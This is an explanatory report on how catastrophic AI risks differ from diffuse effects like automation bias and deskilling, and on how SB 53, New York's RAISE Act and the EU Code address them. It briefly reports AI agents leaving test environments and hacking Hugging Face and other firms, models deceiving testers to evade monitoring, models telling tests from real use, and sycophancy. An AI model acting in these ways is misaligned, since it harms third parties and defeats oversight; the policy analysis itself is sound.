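# Catastrophic AI risks and diffuse effects of AI on behaviour and work: how they differ and which governance tools address each

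## What separates a catastrophic AI risk from a diffuse effect

General-purpose AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can write, code, answer questions and carry out tasks in almost any field. Their possible harms range from mass death to changes too slight for the people affected to notice. Laws and company policies for the most capable models deal mainly with the most severe harms, and people who study AI disagree about whether those harms should get most of the attention.

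A model that gives someone with no laboratory training enough help to make a biological weapon poses a catastrophic risk, because that one person could kill thousands. An assistant that drafts contracts, reads scans or reviews computer code has a diffuse effect if it works so well that the lawyers, doctors and engineers who use it gradually check its work less carefully. If a million such professionals each come across 1,000 errors a year in the work they check, and the assistant raises the share they miss from 5% to 6%, each of them misses ten more errors a year. That increase would be hard to notice in one person's work, but it adds up to ten million more missed errors a year.

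Some people argue that gradual harm from AI matters more than its use in building weapons, because gradual harm can reach nearly everyone who uses AI, while very few people will ever try to build a weapon with it. If this argument is right, rules written for catastrophes don't address most of the harm.

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single event that causes mass death or injury, or very large damage, though each law sets its own threshold. A diffuse effect is a change in behaviour, skill or work that is small in each case but spreads across many people and builds up over time. One example is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Another is deskilling, in which people lose an ability, or never acquire it, because a machine does the task. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and US state laws define it as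 one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

### Where the distinction comes from

In the late 2010s, people usually divided AI risks into misuse, where someone uses a system to do harm, and accident, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both categories cover only the last step in a causal chain. Policy then tends to focus on that step too, with ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology and punishment for culprits.

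Their example of what this leaves out is the European railway network of 1914. According to one prominent account of the First World War's origins, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis among largely defensive states into a general war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered. If the railways did contribute to the war, they did so while working as intended and without anyone misusing them.

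Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structure to misuse and accidents as a source of AI risk, meaning the incentives and surroundings in which people make decisions. A structural risk arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single misuse or malfunction. They suggested that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Taking away a malicious person's motive or access can substantially lower the risk of misuse, and a more careful engineer can do the same for accidents. A structural risk stays about as high when one person behaves differently, because others face the same pressures.

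AI can change the pressures on people and states, and existing pressures can make an AI system dangerous. AI could help a state track its rival's missiles and submarines, and the rival, afraid of losing the weapons it keeps for retaliation, might escalate early in a crisis. As an example of the second effect, engineers at Uber had switched off the emergency brake on a self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

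"Structural" describes the cause of a harm and "diffuse" describes the form it takes, so a harm can be one without the other. If better submarine tracking helped bring about a nuclear war, the war would have structural causes but would still be a sudden catastrophe. A single design decision by one company can produce a diffuse effect, such as when it makes a popular chatbot more flattering.

The catastrophic end of the range received a fuller treatment in 2023. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety, whether through physical harm or by disrupting key functions of society on a global scale. They gave four examples of capabilities that might qualify:

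- letting a non-expert design and make biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each person
- carrying out cyberattacks that could cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

Anderljung and colleagues based their proposals on three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse of a widely used model, and models can spread rapidly beyond the reach of safeguards. They therefore wanted to regulate developers early, through safety standards, registration and reporting to a regulator, risk assessment and outside scrutiny before release, and perhaps licences. They wrote that such regulation should be only "one part of a broader policy portfolio", alongside urgent work on the risks of existing systems. They did not present it as a remedy for diffuse effects,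 and a test for weapons knowledge does not help a lawyer who has stopped reading contracts closely.

### Five tests

What a regulator can do about a harm depends largely on whether it comes as one event or as many small changes. An event has a date, a place and a number of victims, so a legislature can set a threshold and require companies to report whatever crosses it. A diffuse effect can be measured only as a rate, such as the share of errors that people miss. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, notes that social and structural risks tend to accumulate "rather than appearing in a single incident". Incident records are therefore a poor guide to them. The OECD's monitor listed approximately 4,600 AI incidents and hazards for 2025, up from 2,700 for 2024. But it draws on media reports, and newspapers are unlikely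 to report that the share of errors a profession misses has risen from 5% to 6%.

Catastrophic risks also depend on a model having particular capabilities, while diffuse effects depend on how people use it. A model without useful knowledge of pathogens cannot help anyone make a weapon from them, but even a fairly weak model can make people careless. Whether it does depends on how often they use it, for which tasks, under what deadlines, and whether anyone rewards them for checking its output. A more accurate model can make people more careless, because they have little reason to look for the remaining errors when it is nearly always right.

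A third test is whether anyone can trace the harm to an actor. Harm from a weapon can be traced to the person who made it and the developer whose model helped, but a decline in checking results from many ordinary decisions by developers, employers and users, each with little effect on the total. Even the statistical link to AI may be hard to establish. Qiao and colleagues cite Bank of Korea research showing that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026. Industries with high exposure to AI accounted for 268,000 of those jobs, but the researchers could not separate AI's effect from other changes in hiring.

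The two also differ in when they can be detected. A developer can question a model about pathogens before the public uses it. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts prepared to inform governments. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which weakens this kind of testing, but developers still have a specific capability to look for in the model.

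Finding out whether an assistant has made its users careless takes an experiment on people, because inspecting the assistant won't reveal it. The smaller the effect, the larger the experiment must be. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed errors from 5% to 6%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need to observe more than 8,000 errors in work checked with the assistant and as many in work checked without it, even if each check were independent. Larger effects are easier to detect. In a mathematics experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, which Qiao and colleagues also cite, students who had practised with an AI tutor that could give answers directly scored about 17% lower in examinations, after losing access to it, than students who had never used one. But no trial that a developer could finish before release would detect an effect that takes ten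 years to build up.

Reversibility is the least reliable of the five tests. Death is final, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that make the model work) after publishing them. Careless checking of an assistant's answers looks easier to correct, by training users or changing how the assistant presents its answers. Deskilling may be harder to undo where people never learned the skill, because a profession could run short of members able to teach it. Slow harm does leave time to respond, provided that somebody notices it.

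### Four cases

The tests give clear results for weapons assistance and fairly clear ones for loss of skill, but conflicting results for a suicide linked to a chatbot and for mass disinformation.

| Test | Weapons assistance | Loss of skill | Suicide linked to a chatbot | Mass disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One event or many small changes | One event | Many small changes | One death, after many conversations | Many messages, sometimes aimed at one event such as an election |
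| Capability or pattern of use | Capability | Pattern of use | Mostly pattern of use, which the product's design influences | Both |
| Traceable to an actor | Usually | Rarely | To a product, though its share in causing the death is open to dispute | Often for a campaign, rarely for a general loss of trust |
| Detectable before release or only in a population | Before release, imperfectly | Mostly in a population | Bad replies before release; added risk of suicide in a population | Persuasiveness before release; effect on the public in a population |
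| Reversible | No | In part, and slowly | Not the death, though the developer can change the product | Single falsehoods often; lost trust slowly |

Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every night for months and then dies by suicide. The death resembles a catastrophe in that it has a date and a victim, and investigators can read the conversations, though one death is far below the scale of a catastrophe. But its causes look diffuse. The chatbot needed no dangerous capability, and the more likely contributors are sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user) and emotional reliance (dependence on a chatbot for comfort or company to a degree that harms the user).

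A single case will rarely settle how much the chatbot contributed, because people who have never used one also take their own lives. Comparing many users with similar non-users could show whether the product raises the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that tens of millions of people use AI companion apps, and that a small proportion of them show signs of growing lonelier and seeing less of other people. Even 0.5% of 20 million users would be 100,000 people.

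Mass disinformation also has features of both. Anderljung and colleagues list it alongside weapons, and usually someone intends to deceive. Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can shift people's beliefs as much as content made by humans. They add that manipulation with AI is documented in the real world but not yet widespread. Before Ireland's presidential election in 2025, a deepfake video circulated that falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing, and the platform removed it after receiving reports. This looks like an ordinary incident that removal can handle. But removing one video does not address the larger worry that many such falsehoods, most with little effect on their own, lead people to distrust everything they see online.

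### How two official schemes sort the same risks

Neither the *International AI Safety Report 2026* nor China's national framework uses catastrophic versus diffuse as its main division. In the report, Bengio and colleagues sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two categories each include both everyday harms and possible catastrophes. Malicious use covers scams and biological weapons, while malfunctions cover fabricated information and loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Most of what this account calls diffuse falls under systemic risks, which cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, including automation bias, weaker critical thinking and companion apps.

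The *International AI Safety Report* and EU law define "systemic risk" differently. The report uses the term for risks that result from widespread use of AI across society and the economy, while EU law uses it for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. Help with a biological weapon could therefore be a systemic risk under EU law, but the report classes it as malicious use.

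China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) classifies AI risks, starting with the technology itself and moving out to its wider effects. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, wrote it under the guidance of the internet regulator. Inherent risks are weaknesses in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities. Application risks come from mistaken, excessive or malicious use. Derivative risks are AI's effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and possibly its escape from human control.

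The last item is surprising because TC260 groups loss of control with social change, whereas Bengio and colleagues group it with unreliable answers. The committee reasons that both loss of control and social change come from AI as a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, rather than from AI as a faulty product or a tool in somebody's hands. It also splits loss of control across other categories, listing models that deceive their testers or refuse a user's instructions under inherent risks, and AI agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative under application risks.

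The derivative category dates from the framework's second version, in 2025. China Daily reported that this version warned that AI might end up "vying with humanity for control" and that products built on human-like interaction can make users emotionally dependent. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng notes that the third version is not mandatory, though regulators may use it as a benchmark. In one of its principles, TC260 calls for grading risks by the scale of use as well as by the setting and the system's level of intelligence. This principle is directly relevant to diffuse effects because it would allow a regulator to treat a small harm as serious when it affects millions of people.

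Qiao and colleagues, who review both schemes, instead sort risks by their impact. They list social and structural risks separately from catastrophic ones, but the categories still overlap. Excessive reliance on AI in important decisions falls under critical systems, and changes in professional competence fall under social and structural risks, although one habit could produce both. They base responses on how urgent a situation is and how widespread, lasting and reversible its consequences could be, rather than on these categories. They call for evaluation before release and a way to shut the system down when harm may be vast and hard to reverse, and for long-term monitoring and early adjustment when harm accumulates slowly.

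### What is left when the categories overlap

The main objection to dividing AI risks into accident, misuse and structure is that most real cases have several causes. The Uber crash involved poor engineering judgement as well as competitive pressure. Mass misinformation involves people who intend to deceive, but also researchers who advance their careers by publishing models that others then misuse. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, concludes that structure is best understood as a perspective one can take on any risk, so it makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural.

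Some readers thought even this overrated the old categories. One objected to calling the Uber crash an accident, since the engineers probably knew they were making the car less safe. A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* offers a scale from law that handles such cases better. It runs from intent through side effects that a person knows will follow, recklessness (knowing there is a chance of harm) and negligence (failing to see a chance one should have seen) to true accident. The Uber engineers would probably fall near recklessness.

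Because of this objection, we cannot assign each case to a single category and count the cases in each. We can still ask, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe did, how far the risk would fall if one person acted differently. Dismissing the Uber engineers, for example, would have left their successors under the same pressure to switch off the brake. The five tests also still apply, because they concern the form of the harm and the evidence for it, which people can assess without first agreeing on who was to blame. When someone dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, a negligent developer, competition for users and troubles that began long before may all have contributed. However much each contributed, a developer that tests only single replies before release will miss effects that build up over months.

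## How frontier-model rules work and what they leave out

Three sets of rules bind the companies that build the most capable models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. All three rely on frontier safety frameworks, in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they respond to finding one. The largest developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily before lawmakers made the practice mandatory.

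### Which models and companies the rules cover

California and New York use the same thresholds. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. The 10^26 operations include later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Most duties fall on large developers. California's legislature said in the statute's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that it wanted to alert the public to risks from the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies. It acknowledged that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that addressing those risks may require another law.

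The EU AI Act applies its strictest model rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has this risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Developers can comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers these models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years and urged the Commission to update the threshold and consider criteria other than computing power.

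None of these rules imposes duties on an organisation merely for using a frontier model. They do not cover a hospital group whose 50,000 staff consult one every day, for example, although the EU has separate rules for deployers, the organisations that use AI in their own work.

### What developers must publish and report

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, use of outside assessors, protection of unreleased model weights and response to incidents. It must also cover models used only internally, including the risk that one of them circumvents oversight. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days.

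Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new model, listing its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe how much outsiders were involved. They also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The public won't see these internal-use summaries, because the law exempts them from public-records requests.

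A frontier developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
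- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

New York's law follows California's closely. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025, and an amendment of March 2026 brought its key definitions into line with SB 53. The main difference, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add reporting requirements by regulation. Large developers must also register with this office and, if privately held, name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company.

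Companies that sign the EU Code must also decide whether a model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. They identify the risks, analyse each one and compare the results with criteria they have set in advance, leaving a safety margin in case their tests understate what the model can do. If the risks are not acceptable, the companies must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. They send their unredacted framework and a report on each model, with detailed reasons for going ahead, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

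| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act with the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Who carries most duties | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Providers of models with systemic risk |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
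| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general; the new office for registration | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The fines in California and the EU differ more than the duties do. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1 million per violation under California's SB 53 and $300 million under the EU rules. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is unclear what would count in California as a company violating its own framework.

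Illinois joined the two states in July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), its law is the first of the three to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

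### Two harms under California's definition

SB 53's main duties depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, which New York adopted with minor changes. The law defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or damage to or loss of property exceeds $1 billion. The harm must also arise "from a single incident" in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

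- provides expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

The legislature excluded lawful activity of the federal government. It also excluded harm from information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

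Suppose a model guides someone with no laboratory training through making a pathogen, and one release of it kills 60 people. The release is a single incident, the help was at expert level and more than 50 people died, so the case meets the definition unless the person could have found much the same instructions elsewhere. The developer's duties begin well before any such incident, because its framework must describe how it tests models for this capability and what it does if it finds that a model has it.

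In the earlier example, a million professionals miss ten million more errors a year because of their AI assistants. If one in 100,000 of those errors killed somebody, 100 people would die every year, about twice the threshold in SB 53. But the law would not apply, whatever the total, because it covers only deaths from a "single incident", and these would happen separately in different hospitals, buildings and vehicles.

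Deleting those words would not be enough to cover the professionals. An engineer who has stopped checking an assistant's calculations might approve a faulty footbridge that collapses and kills 60 people. That would be a single incident with enough deaths to qualify, but the model would not have helped anyone build a weapon or evaded anyone's control. The second item on the list comes closest, since an engineer who approves everything arguably provides no meaningful oversight. But a wrong calculation is not a cyberattack, and it would not be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human colleague had made it. The list of three types of conduct is therefore enough by itself to exclude most harm from careless checking, even disasters.

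The law has no built-in way to widen its definition of "catastrophic risk". From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This annual review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so changing it would be up to the legislature.

### How far the EU text reaches

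Signatories of the EU Code must assess four specified risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Only harmful manipulation has no counterpart in SB 53. The Code describes it as "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The Code particularly mentions influence that builds up over a conversation and people cannot reasonably detect.

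That description fits a propaganda campaign better than it fits most diffuse effects. "Strategic" and "targeting" suggest that a person or a model is pursuing an aim. A chatbot that flatters people because its developer trained it on their approval may distort their beliefs without any such aim, and an assistant may make engineers careless without trying to persuade them of anything. A separate part of the AI Act bans certain manipulative systems.

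The Code also requires signatories to compile a list of other risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must draw on examples in an appendix, which include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes. Emotional reliance on a chatbot could go on the list under public health, and a profession's loss of skill under society as a whole. The appendix also lists a model's number of users and level of human oversight as possible sources of risk.

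But a risk on this list only counts as a systemic risk if it has three essential characteristics. It must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, and that impact must be able to spread at scale through the companies and products that build on the model. A decline in checking across several professions could have the second and third characteristics, but the first is an obstacle because using a model that is years behind the frontier can also make a lawyer careless.

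A regulator could reply that people delegate more work as models improve, so the newest models make the problem worse. The appendix gives this some support, since it mentions risks that grow with a model's capabilities or reach. However, it treats such growth as a contributing characteristic, which informs the assessment but cannot replace the essential characteristics. The experts who led the drafting favoured the narrow reading and asked the Commission to state that the obligations apply only to risks specific to frontier capabilities.

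A signatory must consider and analyse diffuse effects, but it can stop there if it concludes that they are not systemic. It makes that judgement itself, though the AI Office can question it. If it decides that an effect is systemic, it must also develop scenarios, run evaluations, estimate how probable and severe the harm is, monitor the model after release and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must define measurable tiers based on capabilities for the four specified risks, but for other risks it may use different criteria where tiers are unsuitable.

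### How frameworks set capability thresholds

A developer starts with a route to severe harm, such as a novice making a known pathogen, and defines a threshold as the capabilities a model would need to make that route much easier. Tests during development then show roughly how close a model is to the threshold. In the system that Stelling and colleagues use as their standard, each risk threshold has a matching safeguard threshold. A model that reaches the first must have protection that reaches the second, such as filters that stop it answering questions about pathogens and stronger security against theft of its weights. If the developer can't provide that protection, it pauses development or release until it can.

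The EU Code also requires at least one tier above the model's current level, so the company has to plan for the next level before a model reaches it. This method works when a recognisable capability causes the harm, but no model test score marks the point where doctors stop looking carefully at scans.

Persuasion is a borderline case, and developers have treated it differently. OpenAI made it one of four tracked categories in the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, in December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and a model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the April 2025 version and said it would address the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its products in political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

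Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk of severe harm that is plausible, measurable and new, and whose effects are immediate or impossible to remedy. The company defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A gradual loss of skill might reach that scale, but it would not be immediate, and OpenAI could argue that retraining people would remedy it. However, OpenAI has signed the EU Code, so for the models it offers in Europe, it must still set measurable tiers for harmful manipulation.

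Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, two months after the EU Code made it one of the four specified risks. The new threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, likely causing severe harm. This again requires misuse and severe harm, so it would not cover a chatbot that slowly makes its users dependent.

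OpenAI deals with emotional reliance outside its framework. In October 2025 it said it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model, but a poor result does not trigger the framework's safeguards.

### How well the rules serve their own purpose

The frameworks are weak even on catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria they had adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting methods that others already use.

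The most common weakness was vague language. Companies wrote that they "may consider" a step as serious as pausing development, without saying who would decide. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Some had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification. Most scored near zero on looking for previously unidentified risks, because they concentrated on fixed categories such as weapons and cyberattacks. A company that tests only for listed dangers is also unlikely to notice diffuse effects, such as a slow change in how people use its product.

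These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it promised. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and their scoring involved judgement. They added that low marks may be natural for a field so much younger than aviation. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management by developers was still voluntary, and found little evidence of how well it works in practice.

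SB 53 does not require any particular safeguard, which is a common objection to it. A large developer must describe how it approaches "applying mitigations" and must follow its own framework, but the law sets no maximum level of risk. A company can therefore comply by promising little and doing little, and it risks fines if it promises more and falls short. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publication lets outsiders compare companies, as Stelling and colleagues did. The legislature wrote that it aimed for transparency and that safety would depend partly on developers taking due care. The EU Code goes further by making release conditional on acceptable risk, but the developer still proposes the criteria for what is acceptable.

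The rules faced a test in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision) had left their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three other firms.

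An agent that hacks companies without human oversight resembles the second type of conduct in SB 53's definition. But if nobody died or was injured and the damage stayed below $1 billion, the developer would probably not have to report it as a critical safety incident. Loss of control only counts when it causes death or bodily injury. The main exception would be an agent that deceived its developer to get past controls, in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Companies' frameworks must still cover risks from internal use, and their regular summaries to the Office of Emergency Services could mention such events, but those summaries are confidential. Without a required incident report, California may learn of such an attack from the news.

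The EU can act on a wider range of events. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case of these agents as the first test of that power. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to models still being tested, and some argue that its research exemption covers this kind of testing. However, both companies have signed the Code, which commits them to managing risks throughout a model's life, including during development. In early December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and according to Stanciuc it could open formal investigations before the end of the month.

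### Whether federal law will replace the state laws

The American rules may soon change. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal law overrides some state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. The privacy group EPIC argues that the administration has no power to override state law in this way.

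Congress does have that power but had not used it by the end of November. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The leading proposal is the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), published in July, names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the act's targets. The act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

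In exchange, the bill would give the federal government stronger powers than any of the three states has. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to continuously assess whether their safeguards are adequate. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development, release or internal use. A company that ignored such an order would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day. In November Trahan called for what Broadband Breakfast describes as "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, which improves the prospects of that version.

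The FRONTIER Act would not extend the rules to diffuse effects, because it also defines catastrophic risk as harm from a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct. But states could still address these effects in other ways. Even the July version preserves general laws, rules for deployers and users, and protections for minors, so a state could, for example, tell hospitals how to check an assistant's output. Broadband Breakfast points out that states could have less freedom to do this if courts read the word "developer" broadly.

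### What developers and researchers study

Laws are only one influence on which harms receive attention. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords on a range of harms in the technical documents that seven developers published with their models between 2022 and 2025, including those for GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. They checked by hand that each keyword was used in the relevant sense. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the beginning, and weapons and cyberattacks received more attention in the last two years. Deskilling and addiction received very little attention.

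They found a similar pattern in research. Of about 18,000 papers at the leading AI conferences in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety in some form, but only ten dealt with threats to cognition or mental health. Two concerned addiction and none concerned deskilling. The most common safety topics were false information and discrimination. Papers on malicious use, which included weapons and cyberattacks, were much less common, so these figures do not show that work on catastrophes displaced research on cognition, mental health, addiction or deskilling.

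Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations. Companies concentrate on harms that the law already covers. They also concentrate on harms that would drive customers away, such as offensive or false answers. Toxic text is easier to identify than a slow change in a person. Companies and academics both favour problems on which they can make quick progress. Universities follow the industry's agenda because companies have the money, computing power and much of the talent. Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that this list rests heavily on their perception, and they did not test it.

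The first explanation is plausible for discrimination, which the law has long prohibited. It explains less about weapons, since developers published frameworks on catastrophic risk before any law required them to, and companies influenced lawmakers on this subject at least as much as the other way around.

The count of ten papers is probably too low. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched only titles and abstracts, and there were too many papers to check the results by hand. Their published keywords for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation". The full list does not include "automation bias" or "sycophancy", so the search could miss a paper on either subject. They also left out many of the venues that publish such research. They themselves cite a study of critical thinking among office workers that appeared at a human-computer interaction conference, and a study of doctors who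 perform colonoscopies that appeared in a medical journal.

The survey of company documents also ends in 2025, so it can capture little of the effect of OpenAI's decision that October to test for emotional reliance. A keyword count measures mentions, and a company can mention a harm without acting on it. Better keywords probably would not close such a large gap, but the exact ratio of ten to 18,000 deserves little weight.

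### The case for narrow rules

Supporters of narrow rules can accept all of this and still think the laws have the right scope. Part of their case is that, as Stelling and colleagues note, aviation and nuclear power became safer by learning from accidents, but an engineered pandemic might not leave that chance. This justifies imposing duties before a model is released, even though nobody has been harmed yet. By contrast, most diffuse effects develop slowly enough for people to study them and change course.

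Narrow rules are also easier to enforce. A state attorney general can establish whether a company published its framework and reported an incident within 15 days. If SB 53 also covered damage to professional judgement, the attorney general would have to prove that one model had raised a profession's error rate by a percentage point. The developer would not know clearly what to test for, and might be the wrong company to punish. A hospital that gives its radiologists 30 seconds per scan has more influence over how carefully they look than the company that built the model.

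Regulators also have limited staff. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people just to supervise the most advanced models properly. If the unit also had to cover mental health, education and employment, which other authorities already know more about, it would have less time for weapons and loss of control.

The weak point in this argument is its assumption that other authorities will act. A medical regulator can set rules for checking scans, but it usually can't see how thousands of doctors use a chatbot. The developer often can, because it runs the service and has records of its use. A legislature could keep the narrow definition of catastrophic risk and still require developers to share this data in a form that protects privacy. Nobody would first have to prove that the model had caused harm.

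## How relying on AI changes professional skill and judgement

Automation bias and deskilling can both lead a professional to miss an AI system's mistake. A professional with automation bias has the skill to catch the mistake but doesn't use it, and needs a reason to check more carefully. Deskilling means that the skill has weakened through disuse or was never acquired. Someone whose skill has weakened needs practice, and someone who never learned it needs teaching.

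### When experts stop checking

Automation bias develops through decisions that each seem sensible. An AI assistant offers an answer before the expert has worked one out. Checking the answer takes time and rarely reveals an error, so the expert gradually checks less. When the assistant is eventually wrong, its answer reads as fluently as the correct ones did, and the expert accepts it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of that last step in Pakistan in mid-2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT if they wished. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations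 for three of the six cases. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received.

Physicians offered unaltered ChatGPT advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered faulty advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The faulty advice contained errors in only half the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

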